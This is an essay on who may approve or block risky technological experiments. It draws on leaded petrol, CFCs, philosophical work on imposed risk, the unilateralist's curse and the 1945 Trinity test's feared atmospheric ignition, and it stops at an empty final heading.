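# Who may approve or block risky technological experiments, and the social licence of technology firms

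## What it means to authorise a risky experiment

A technological experiment is an early use of a technology whose harms nobody can know until people use it. Governments approve some of these experiments in advance and stop others halfway, but many go ahead without any public decision. Some endanger a few workers or a single town, and a few might endanger everyone. Who may approve or block them is a question of both law and political philosophy, and the legal and philosophical answers sometimes differ.

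Leaded petrol is an early and well-documented example. In February 1923 American filling stations began to sell petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which prevents "knocking" (fuel burning too violently) and so allows more efficient engines. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) put sales over the next 27 months at about 300 million gallons. By May 1925 the concentrated compound had killed between 11 and 15 workers, according to a count that the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson gave to a federal conference that month. The deaths did not show what would happen to people who only breathed the exhaust.

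The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the experts facing this difficulty. Joseph Aub, a Harvard specialist on lead, calculated that if all American petrol contained the compound, exhausts would scatter some 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, thought the hazard was real but could not judge its size. He said the only way to find out was to observe many people while their neighbourhoods used the fuel.

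A company that sells an experimental technology is running an experiment on the public, whether or not it means to. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and dangers. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, met this definition, but a new bridge of a familiar design would not. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because engineers have run reactors for over fifty years but are only at the start of storing the waste for ten thousand years.

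Such experiments lack much of what makes a laboratory trial informative. Usually nobody is in charge of the whole experiment or has to record the results. Even the comparison group may disappear. Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked with the manufacturer of leaded petrol, examined men in Columbus, Ohio, because he believed that no one had sold the fuel there, but he found lead in them too. Edsall suspected faulty technique, while a colleague of Henderson's suspected that the fuel had already reached everybody.

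Timing makes the problem worse. Van de Poel starts from the "control dilemma" described by David Collingridge, a theorist of technology. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know its effects. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change.

### Risk, uncertainty and the reach of harm

In the strict sense, risk is danger with known odds, as when an insurer can estimate how many of its drivers will crash next year. When the odds are unknown, the danger is called uncertainty. Doctors in 1925 had known for a century that lead dust poisons people, but none of them could estimate the probability of poisoning from street air. People usually call both "risk", and risk imposition means exposing others to a chance of harm they did not choose, whether or not anyone knows the odds.

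Sometimes people do not know what kind of harm to look for. Phillips, in *Du Pont Introduces Freon*, dates the launch of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to December 1930, when they replaced more poisonous refrigerants and looked like an advance in safety. Cumberland, Hibbs and Hoch, in *Overview*, explain that the chemical stability that made CFCs useful also keeps them intact until they reach the stratosphere, where they threaten the ozone layer, a danger that no toxicity test would have revealed. Dialogue Earth recounts that when the US Congress took up the problem in the 1970s, it restricted the nonessential uses first and did not wait for scientists to agree. Further research then made the science less certain for a while.

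CFCs also differ from a dangerous factory in how far their harm spreads. When harm is local, a town council or a state can at least claim to represent the people in danger, some of whom may be able to move away, and other places can learn from an accident. No body represents everyone on Earth, and nobody can move away from a damaged ozone layer. Van de Poel favours introducing technologies in small steps and correcting mistakes, but this works only for mistakes that people can survive and reverse. He also warns that unlikely catastrophes such as "grey goo" (tiny self-copying robots that consume the planet) can draw attention away from more likely problems.

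Medicine handles imposed risks mainly through informed consent, but van de Poel thinks this approach cannot simply be applied to technological experiments. Developers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could, requiring unanimous consent would let any one person block an experiment, however large the benefit to everyone else. The facts people would need in order to consent may also not exist yet. His 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment therefore include approval by "democratically legitimized bodies" instead of individual consent. Since a majority might sacrifice a minority, he adds that the people in the experiment should be able to influence it and to withdraw. This leaves the problem of deciding which body should give approval and what makes that approval valid.

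### Legal authority, legitimate authority and perceived legitimacy

Legal authority is the power that existing law gives a body to permit or forbid something. Legitimate authority is a right to decide, which those affected have good reason to accept, and a body can have legal authority without it. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* treats legitimacy as a question of a body's standing to exercise power, which arises for municipalities as much as for states or international agencies. A body or firm has perceived legitimacy when those affected believe it has the right to act, whether or not the belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime's legitimacy lay in people's faith in it. Philosophers who use the word normatively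 want a standard for judging whether that faith is justified, and they disagree about what the standard is.

At the 1925 conference on tetraethyl lead, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming had no legal authority over the fuel but a good deal of perceived legitimacy, at least with the companies. The US Public Health Service transcript records him opening the conference by admitting that no federal law gave his service jurisdiction over shipments of the compound between states, even if it proved injurious. States and cities held the power to restrict it. Yet Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation and the companies behind it, asked Cumming to weigh the evidence and help them see where their duty lay.

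It is hard to tell how much of this was belief and how much was tactics. When delegates proposed that sales stop during an inquiry, Howard was inclined to agree with the policy but objected "most strenuously" to the conference adopting it. A company's deference also isn't evidence of what the people breathing the exhaust believed. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau came closest to the question of legitimate authority. She moved that only public money fund the inquiry and that its results go back to a public conference where workers had delegates. Those conditions might have given an exposed person reason to accept the verdict.

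Good results also do not settle who has the right to decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) separates whether an AI system pursues the right objectives safely from who has the right to set them. Its main evidence is social media, which let far more people publish, while many of them came to ask why a handful of firms should govern public speech. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, meaning that people accept an authority as rightful, so his argument shows that people may reject a system that works well, but not whether they are right to reject it.

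### Six ways to control a technology

Societies have a limited set of tools for controlling a new technology. The tools differ most in who must prove what, and when.

| Form of control | How it works | Who carries the burden of proof | When the decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Nobody may proceed until a public body permits it | The developer, who must show acceptable safety | Before use |
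| General standards | Anyone may proceed who follows rules common to all | The regulator, who must justify the rule and prove a breach | When the regulator writes the rule, and again at each breach |
| Liability after harm | Anyone may proceed but must pay for damage | The injured person | After the harm |
| Moratorium | Work or sales halt for a time, by choice or by law | Usually whoever wants to resume | After the first doubts, before wider use |
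| Self-regulation | A profession or firm sets and enforces its own rules | Critics, who must persuade the profession or firm | Whenever it chooses |
| No control | No rule addresses the harm | Critics, who must persuade a government to act | Often after people depend on the technology |

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) contrasts two extremes, a revolutionary cancer drug that would have needed a decade of trials before sale and the iPhone, which Apple simply launched. Technical rules did apply to the handset, but nobody had to approve its effects on society. Linnet Taylor makes a similar complaint about the first years of ChatGPT in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology). She writes that medicine acquired its ethical codes after Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study, whereas developers of generative AI experiment on whole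 societies without comparable checks. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, many AI projects escape review because ethics committees do not count them as a direct intervention in the body or life of an individual.

Much of the 1925 quarrel was over the burden of proof. Aub wanted evidence that leaded exhaust was not poisonous before the fuel returned to the market, which amounts to prior approval. Howard, who called the compound an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petroleum, held that only proof of harm could justify stopping it. When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on which rule applies.

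Francis Patterson, chief of hygiene and engineering at Pennsylvania's Department of Labor and Industry, objected that under Aub's rule there would be no users to study, because nobody could sell the fuel. Haven Emerson of Columbia University answered that doctors could test people who handled the fuel while it stayed off general retail sale. Drug trials rest on the same idea. This approach works well for harms that appear quickly in small groups, but less well for a poison that accumulates in the body over years.

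Sales had already stopped on 5 May 1925, under a voluntary moratorium. A company representative told the conference that the board had acted without any pressure. The Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead (1959) wrote that the halt came at the Surgeon General's suggestion. On either account, no federal law required the halt.

Cumming then appointed a committee of seven, which reported the following January. Howell and colleagues found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that the states adopted proper regulations, and replaced the moratorium with general standards. Their wording put the burden of proof on those seeking to ban the fuel, as Howard had wanted. Edsall signed the report. The committee conceded that it had studied few people for a short time and that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and it asked that the research continue.

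Self-regulation had a mixed record in the same affair. On the advice of its medical committee, the company withdrew the concentrated fluid from filling stations, which removed a serious danger to their staff. Kehoe promised that distribution would end immediately if anyone showed an actual hazard. But Henderson told the conference that the company had asked him to investigate in 1922, then dropped the matter after he and others insisted on freedom to investigate as they chose. The company replied that it had turned to the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University, but on either account it was choosing its own examiners.

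Henderson illustrated liability with the hat-makers of Danbury, Connecticut, whom mercury had poisoned so badly that some could not lift a glass of water. Ordinary doctors failed to recognise the cause. Once specialists could testify to it, an official awarded compensation, insurers passed the cost back to the manufacturers, and conditions began to improve. Liability therefore works only if someone can trace an injury to its source, which is hard with slow lead poisoning. It also offers little protection against a disaster too large for any firm to pay for.

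### Social licence and four questions

A social licence to operate is the continuing acceptance of a project or firm by the people it affects. No office issues it, and those people can withdraw it at any time. A body with legal authority issues a permit on a known date and on written terms, and the holder can defend it in court. The term "social licence" developed in the mining industry, where a mine can hold every permit it needs and still lack a social licence.

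Acceptance is poor evidence of safety. A naval officer at the 1925 conference said the Navy had withdrawn two foul-smelling fuels because crews reacted so badly to them. The same men spilled leaded petrol on themselves without hesitation, and their officers had trouble making them wash it off.

Anyone examining a technological experiment can ask who decided, by what right, whether those at risk could refuse, and what followed. For leaded petrol, the decision lay with a company and a committee that had no power to bind it. The company relied on the absence of a federal prohibition, and the committee on its expertise. Drivers could buy another fuel, and some cities and states banned leaded petrol in the mid-1920s, but pedestrians could not choose which exhaust they breathed. According to the historical article *Ethyl lead gas history*, fifty years passed before scientific, court and regulatory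 challenges had any influence, and independent research led to an international phase-out only after that.

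## Arguments for and against society's right to refuse

Philosophers and legal theorists disagree about who may stop an experiment and on what grounds. One view is that pedestrians in 1925 were wronged because nobody asked whether they would breathe leaded exhaust, even if the lead never made them ill. The opposite extreme is that a company may sell any product until someone proves the product harmful. Others defend several positions in between.

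### Consent and the problem of driving

The simplest argument for a right to refuse is that people should decide what risks are imposed on their bodies. If a surgeon may not operate on people without their permission, a factory owner should not endanger their lungs without it either. Medical research roughly follows this rule. It is harder to apply outside medicine, because almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, asked how high the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that risk is itself a violation, and he could not find a principled answer.

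One possible answer is to forbid any action for which the probability of a harm multiplied by its size exceeds a fixed threshold. Nozick objected that the natural-rights tradition counts even the theft of a penny as a violation, so it has no obvious point at which to start ignoring small chances of large losses. Setting the threshold at zero is no better. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a right never to face any risk of death from others would forbid them to drive in your town. If everyone's actual consent were necessary, you could veto your neighbour's car and he could veto your coal fire, leading to a "society of stalemates".

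McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thinks that Nozick's own argument can be answered, but that a moral view based on rights, by its nature, cannot handle risk. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, is more hopeful. He agrees that a right against all imposed risks would drastically restrict freedom, but he does not conclude that imposing them is harmless, and he looks for criteria that separate acceptable risks from the rest.

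Another approach is to let people impose risks if they pay compensation. Nozick considered paying either the people who are hurt or everyone who was exposed. Paying everyone is fairer, but working out each person's exposure would be very expensive. Paying only the victims is cheaper, but does little for those who die. Compensation also does not address fear. A man might think his neighbour lucky to get $2,000 for an arm broken in an accident. He would feel differently if a stranger told him, "I might break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do." If the stranger then chose somebody else, the man would have spent a month afraid and received nothing.

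The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people could compensate each other for risks by exchanging permissions. Under this arrangement, everyone may impose normal risks on everyone else, and in return each person gains the freedom to pursue his own ends. Nozick replied that a child who dies from such a risk never received the benefit.

Hansson objects to adding up benefits and harms without asking who gets them. For Sweden as a whole, the wealth from a polluting plant may outweigh the harm to health, but the people living beside it bear the whole health risk and receive a small share of the wealth. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, since even people without cars rely on ambulances and deliveries. Leaded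 petrol is harder to justify, because a pedestrian in 1925 breathed the exhaust and got little from a more efficient engine.

Hansson's example of a gas leak at a chemical factory shows how fair exchange differs from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a 0.1% chance of dying, for ten expected deaths in total. Minimising expected deaths means sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one person. It would be different if the repairman volunteered, so consent still matters even in a system of fair exchange.

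### A vote for everyone affected

The people exposed to an exchange of risks have an obvious claim to judge whether it is fair. Under what political theorists call the all-affected principle, anyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), by the philosopher Robert Goodin, argues that this would give a vote on many decisions to nearly everyone on Earth. Whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes, so the vote must include everyone whom any of the options might affect. National electorates at best approximate this group, because people who live near each other usually affect each other most.

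A country's voters are a good enough approximation of the people affected by a smoky factory, but they were a much worse one for CFCs, since foreigners had no vote on American sales. Future people are represented even less well, because they cannot vote or complain. If a parliament appoints a guardian for them, nobody can check whether the guardian has understood what they want.

Defenders of the principle can reply that an incomplete electorate is still better than a company deciding alone. Governments can also protect outsiders without giving them a vote, through treaties, consultation and compensation. I find this convincing for harms that can be repaired. A vote by people alive today gives much weaker authority to accept a permanent risk, because most of the people who would bear it may not have been born.

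Having a say can also have little effect. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people AI systems affect should help set the systems' objectives and acceptable risks. It uses Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", whose eight rungs run from manipulation to citizen control. Consultation is in the middle, because officials may listen and then do as they planned. The paper finds that users of AI usually get no higher than consultation. Grace Burnham was on a similar rung in 1925, when she could speak at the conference on leaded petrol but the company did not need her agreement.

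### When experts may decide

Mushkani and colleagues concede that the need for technical oversight may limit participation in fields such as healthcare. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of why anyone should defer to a better-informed authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate when obeying it helps people follow the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. A patient already has reason to avoid a drug that will damage her liver, but she cannot run a clinical trial. If a drug regulator can judge the evidence better than she can, she has reason to accept its ruling, whether or not it was elected.

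The regulator of a risky experiment mostly gives orders to the developer, which already has a strong reason not to poison people. On Raz's view, the regulator has legitimate authority if the developer would act on that reason better by obeying the regulator than by trusting its own scientists, who may be hoping for a particular answer. This authority may cover some questions and not others. A toxicologist may know better than anyone how much lead a lung absorbs, but she has no special insight into whether cheaper fuel is worth a given number of deaths.

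An experimental technology may not have any experts yet. Hansson notes that experts have often been wrong, and that for everyone else the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. People who distrust an official estimate are therefore not being irrational, and the committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 is a fair example of the kind of error they fear.

A follower of Raz can answer that a regulator only has to do better than the firm would do alone. An agency that can order monitoring and halt sales may do so even when it cannot predict the harm. There is still the democratic objection that being right does not give anyone the right to rule. Raz partly accepted this objection, agreeing that on some questions it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Whether a town should accept a danger for the benefit of outsiders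 seems to me to be one of those questions.

### Liberty and the default of permission

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill gave even wider protection to thought and discussion, because a suppressed opinion may turn out to be true. This is a strong argument against forbidding research merely because its conclusions are unwelcome, but it does not obviously entitle a researcher to test the results on other people.

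Publication can make it hard to separate inquiry from action. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how staff at *The Progressive* magazine then pieced together the mechanism and printed it. They thought secrecy was keeping nuclear policy from public scrutiny, and that this mattered more than the risk of helping other countries get the bomb.

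Mill held that an action fell outside the sphere of liberty once it posed a definite risk of damage to other people, even if no one had yet been hurt. This test is hard to apply to experimental technologies, because their risks are real but seldom definite. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, unless critics make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thought society could deal with most other problems as they appeared.

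A prohibition also harms people, often people who would have hurt nobody. Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy who might drive all his life without an accident. Banning him from driving would harm him greatly and might protect no one. Nozick was therefore drawn to the idea that people who gain safety from a ban should compensate those it restricts. But even Nozick, a leading libertarian, thought neighbours could refuse some experiments without paying compensation. If a manufacturer wants to use an efficient but very risky process, for example, nearby residents may stop him and owe him nothing for his lost profits.

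He also worried about people who take risks when they could never pay for the harm they might cause. Forbidding all such risks would leave people little freedom, but allowing them all would leave some people to suffer the harm from risks that others chose to take. No firm could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster, so the same problem applies to any firm that risks causing one.

Van de Poel adds that the usual rule, that firms may do as they like unless they harm others, assumes somebody knows whether they will cause harm. He thinks that where unknown harm is always possible, it must at least be reasonable to expect some benefit to society. A supporter of Thierer could reply that officials are no better at foreseeing benefits than harms, and that a committee would have rejected many inventions people now value. That is probably true, but it matters less if nobody can undo the harm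 after discovering it.

### Precaution and the risks of refusing

The precautionary principle reverses Thierer's default when the danger is serious. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a cautiously worded version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions in effect require prior approval.

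The case for acting before harm is proven is partly statistical. Scientists put the burden of proof on whoever claims to have found an effect, which keeps errors out of the textbooks. Hansson argues that a government would be unwise to apply the same standard, because some serious harms never meet it. As a rule of thumb, studies of human populations reliably detect an increase in the rate of a disease only if it is about 10% or more. The lifetime risk from common fatal diseases such as heart disease is around 10%, so a pollutant could kill one extra person in every hundred exposed without being detected. That is at least a thousand times the risk of death usually proposed as tolerable, which is one in 100,000 or one in a million.

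The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Refusing a technology carries risks too, so a rule against taking any unproven risk forbids both adopting the technology and refusing it. A strict regulator in 1930 could have kept CFCs off the market, but households would then have been left with refrigerants that were more poisonous. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, especially new ones, and overlook the rest.

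Sunstein's objection to precaution as a general rule is strong, but he accepted a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes. Hansson's discussion of averages helps explain why catastrophes might be different. If a region can expect 300 deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones, the compulsory rule will almost certainly save lives, because chance evens out over many accidents. Chance can't even out in this way for a nuclear war, and a policy of taking risks whenever the expected outcome is good works only if people survive to take later ones.

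### Conditions for an acceptable experiment

*Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger first published in 1983, describes engineering as a social experiment. It proposes that the subjects should give informed consent, whereas the arguments above treat the decision as a choice between permission and refusal. When nobody can identify the subjects individually, someone must spread the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand, and a group whose members share the subjects' interests, concerns and exposure must consent on their behalf.

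Van de Poel asks whether this group has to be unanimous. If it does, the veto problem remains, because any one member could block the experiment. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still consent. He therefore went back to the principles behind consent in medical ethics and compared them with three codes for research on human beings. The Nuremberg Code, the oldest of the three, contains no specific requirements of justice, which the later codes added. His 16 conditions fall under four principles.

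| Principle | What the conditions require |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the experiment; be able and willing to stop it; contain the risks; scale up gradually; keep alternatives open; do not weaken society's resilience |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people in the experiment; get approval from a democratically legitimised body; let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it |
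| Be just | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; keep harm reversible or compensate for it |

The condition about resilience comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned that trying to prevent every foreseen danger can leave people less able to cope with unforeseen ones. His warning is a useful corrective to strong versions of precaution.

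Van de Poel treats each condition on the list as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and experience may lead people to revise the conditions. This makes the framework flexible, but it also lets a developer argue that an experiment's benefits outweigh whichever condition it fails to meet. Some experiments cannot meet all the conditions. For example, nobody can withdraw from an experiment on the whole atmosphere. Much then depends on who approves the experiment, and there may be several bodies in different countries, any one of which can approve it.

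### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two imported rabbits in Australia, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use the story to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be mistaken.

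Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The unilateralist's curse can arise without greed or recklessness, even when all the actors want what is best for everyone and their individual judgements are unbiased.

Suppose ten laboratories can each carry out a project that is in fact harmful. Each judges the project independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe and going ahead. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. With fifty laboratories, it would be 92%. In general, if N actors each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

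Now suppose the project is good and each of the ten holds a veto. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the calculation is the same, and somebody blocks the project about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their main example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions. A right to refuse therefore has a similar problem if too many people hold it separately.

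| Rule for ten independent judges, each wrong 5% of the time | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may go ahead | About 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Six of the ten must agree | About 3 in a million | About 6 in 100,000 |
| Any one may veto | About 1 in 10 trillion | About 40% |

Voting appears so reliable here because the judges are assumed to make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed study, they will be wrong together, and every rule will fail about 5% of the time. Real experts read the same journals, so their mistakes are usually partly correlated. The choice between the two extreme rules also depends on the stakes. A veto that blocks four in ten good projects sacrifices a lot of benefit, but it may be worth having if the harmful project would be a catastrophe.

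Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people become less ready to act or block alone until the bias disappears. People can share their evidence before deciding, though this may not produce agreement and may be dangerous if the evidence needs to stay secret. Or they can discount their own optimism by asking what the project is probably worth if everybody else has looked at it and decided against it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, a lone actor should proceed whenever the estimated value is above zero, but when there are four actors, each should proceed only if their estimate exceeds the typical size of an error.

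Most people cannot do such calculations, so the paper also suggests deferring to a group, with people keeping their own opinions but letting a law or a majority vote decide what they do. National law only partly solves the problem, because if each government decides for itself, the most optimistic one will permit the experiment and the curse will reappear among states.

Another question, which Bostrom and colleagues leave open, is who should vote. A vote among those able to carry out the project is easy to organise, but they recognise that it may be skewed, since people who thought the idea bad may never have acquired the ability. They also imagine a case in which two of three capable actors favour a project while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. Letting the millions vote may seem morally better, but it raises the difficulties of the all-affected principle again.

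The most serious objection to society's right to refuse is that many scientific and political advances began with someone who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites the paper's concession that universal conformity might not have made the past better.

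Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. They also suggest that past societies were so deferential to authority that the curse did some good by counteracting this deference. Scientists today win prizes for being first and original, so there may no longer be such deference to counteract. This is plausible, but they have not measured it, and their principle would make matters worse in a field where everyone is afraid to act alone.

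## The Trinity test of 1945: a risk accepted in secret

On 16 July 1945, in the New Mexico desert, the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion. Some of its physicists had feared that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, but they concluded that it could not. The test, code-named Trinity, did scatter radioactive dust over ranches and towns, as some of the project's staff had warned it might. Nobody outside the project had a say in whether to take either risk.

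### A question raised in Berkeley

The fear grew out of plans for a larger weapon. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to his colleague Edward Teller that a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, might be hot enough to fuse the nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A small group met in Berkeley in July 1942 to develop the idea. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and five others among those present.

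Bethe described the episode in a 1991 interview, which Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller asked what a bomb would do to the air if it could ignite deuterium. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned.

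Compton was on holiday by a lake in Michigan, where he and Oppenheimer could talk in private. They decided to have the danger calculated but to continue the work, because Germany might build a bomb first. Philip Ball recounts the meeting in *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus) and dates it to 1943, whereas Bethe dated it to 1942.

Probably no elected leader heard about this risk. Daniel Ellsberg wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that there was no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with civilian authorities. In Germany, by contrast, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely, got no clear answer, and discussed the matter with Hitler, who sometimes joked about it. Ball adds that Germany neglected the bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time, not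 because of this risk.

Bethe regarded the question as closed well before the test, but some people at the site were less calm. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. This displeased General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, though *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) quotes his later view that the talk had eased tensions at base camp. Emilio Segrè asked his colleagues whether they were sure, and they said they were. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, he recalls that he still feared an error in the calculation, because "they can always make a slip". James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

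### What it would take to burn the air

Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires enormous heat. A bomb could supply some of that heat. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to release energy faster than it lost it, or the air would cool and the reaction would die out. Most of the lost energy leaves as radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, the electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.

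Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. They dated it August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Konopinski had worked on the problem earlier, but it is not clear how closely the reasoning available before the test matched the later version. The rate at which nitrogen would release energy can be written as:

energy gained per nucleus per second = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

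N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, and Q is the energy released by each fusion. The angle brackets mean an average over all collisions, and the factor of one half avoids counting each pair twice.

Nobody had measured the reaction cross-section, σ, for two nitrogen nuclei, so the three physicists adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They set it at two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), roughly what it would be if nuclei reacted whenever they touched. The measured cross-sections for nitrogen reacting with neutrons reached only about an eighth of a barn. They also initially assumed that the products of each fusion left all their energy on the spot, where it would do most to keep the reaction going.

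The safety factor was the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. It stayed above one at every temperature, so the reaction would always die out, but it shrank as the air got hotter. It was lowest, at about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. A small pocket of hot air would not be enough, because fast particles would escape before they could pass on their energy. At most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, and the bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, radiation leaving such a large mass of hot air would collide with electrons on the way and carry off more of their energy, the effect for which Compton had won his Nobel Prize.

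Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more cautious on the last page. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but conceded a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable". Teller had been franker in a letter to Fermi in October 1945, saying the risks had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

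In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, removed the remaining doubt by calculating that neither the air nor the sea could sustain a runaway fusion reaction under any circumstances. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium as they contain, and even then igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with about 0.02 megatons for Trinity.

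### Compton's three in a million

Popular accounts often add that Compton set a limit on the risk he would accept. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Kent (2003), Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, and the historian James Hershberg, interviewed by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, says three in ten million. Both are about a tenth of the figure Kent gives.

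The probability figure cannot have come from LA-602, because Kent found no probability estimate in it and no results from which anyone could derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 means that the air loses 1.6 units of energy for each unit it gains. It does not measure the probability that the physicists made a mistake.

Ball suspects that parts of the interview never took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. Compton did write there that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". But he gave no odds there, and wrote that the bomb should be built only if there was a firm conclusion that the air and sea could not explode.

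Kent draws the opposite inference. The article made Compton look as if he had gambled with the human race, so he had every reason to say so if Buck had misquoted him, but as far as Kent knows, he never did.

Bethe rejected the figure whenever it came up, but he did not always blame the same person for it. After the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. He always maintained that ignition was impossible, so no probability applied. He also thought Compton kept worrying because he never saw the calculations.

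There is good evidence for the meeting in Michigan and the later calculations. The evidence for the threshold is a single magazine article published fourteen years after the test. Nobody in the dispute has produced a wartime document in which anyone set a numerical limit or approved the test because the risk fell below it. Compton may well have said something like it in 1959. If he did mean three in a million, he was prepared to accept an expected loss of about 7,000 of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, not counting anyone born later.

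### Fallout over New Mexico

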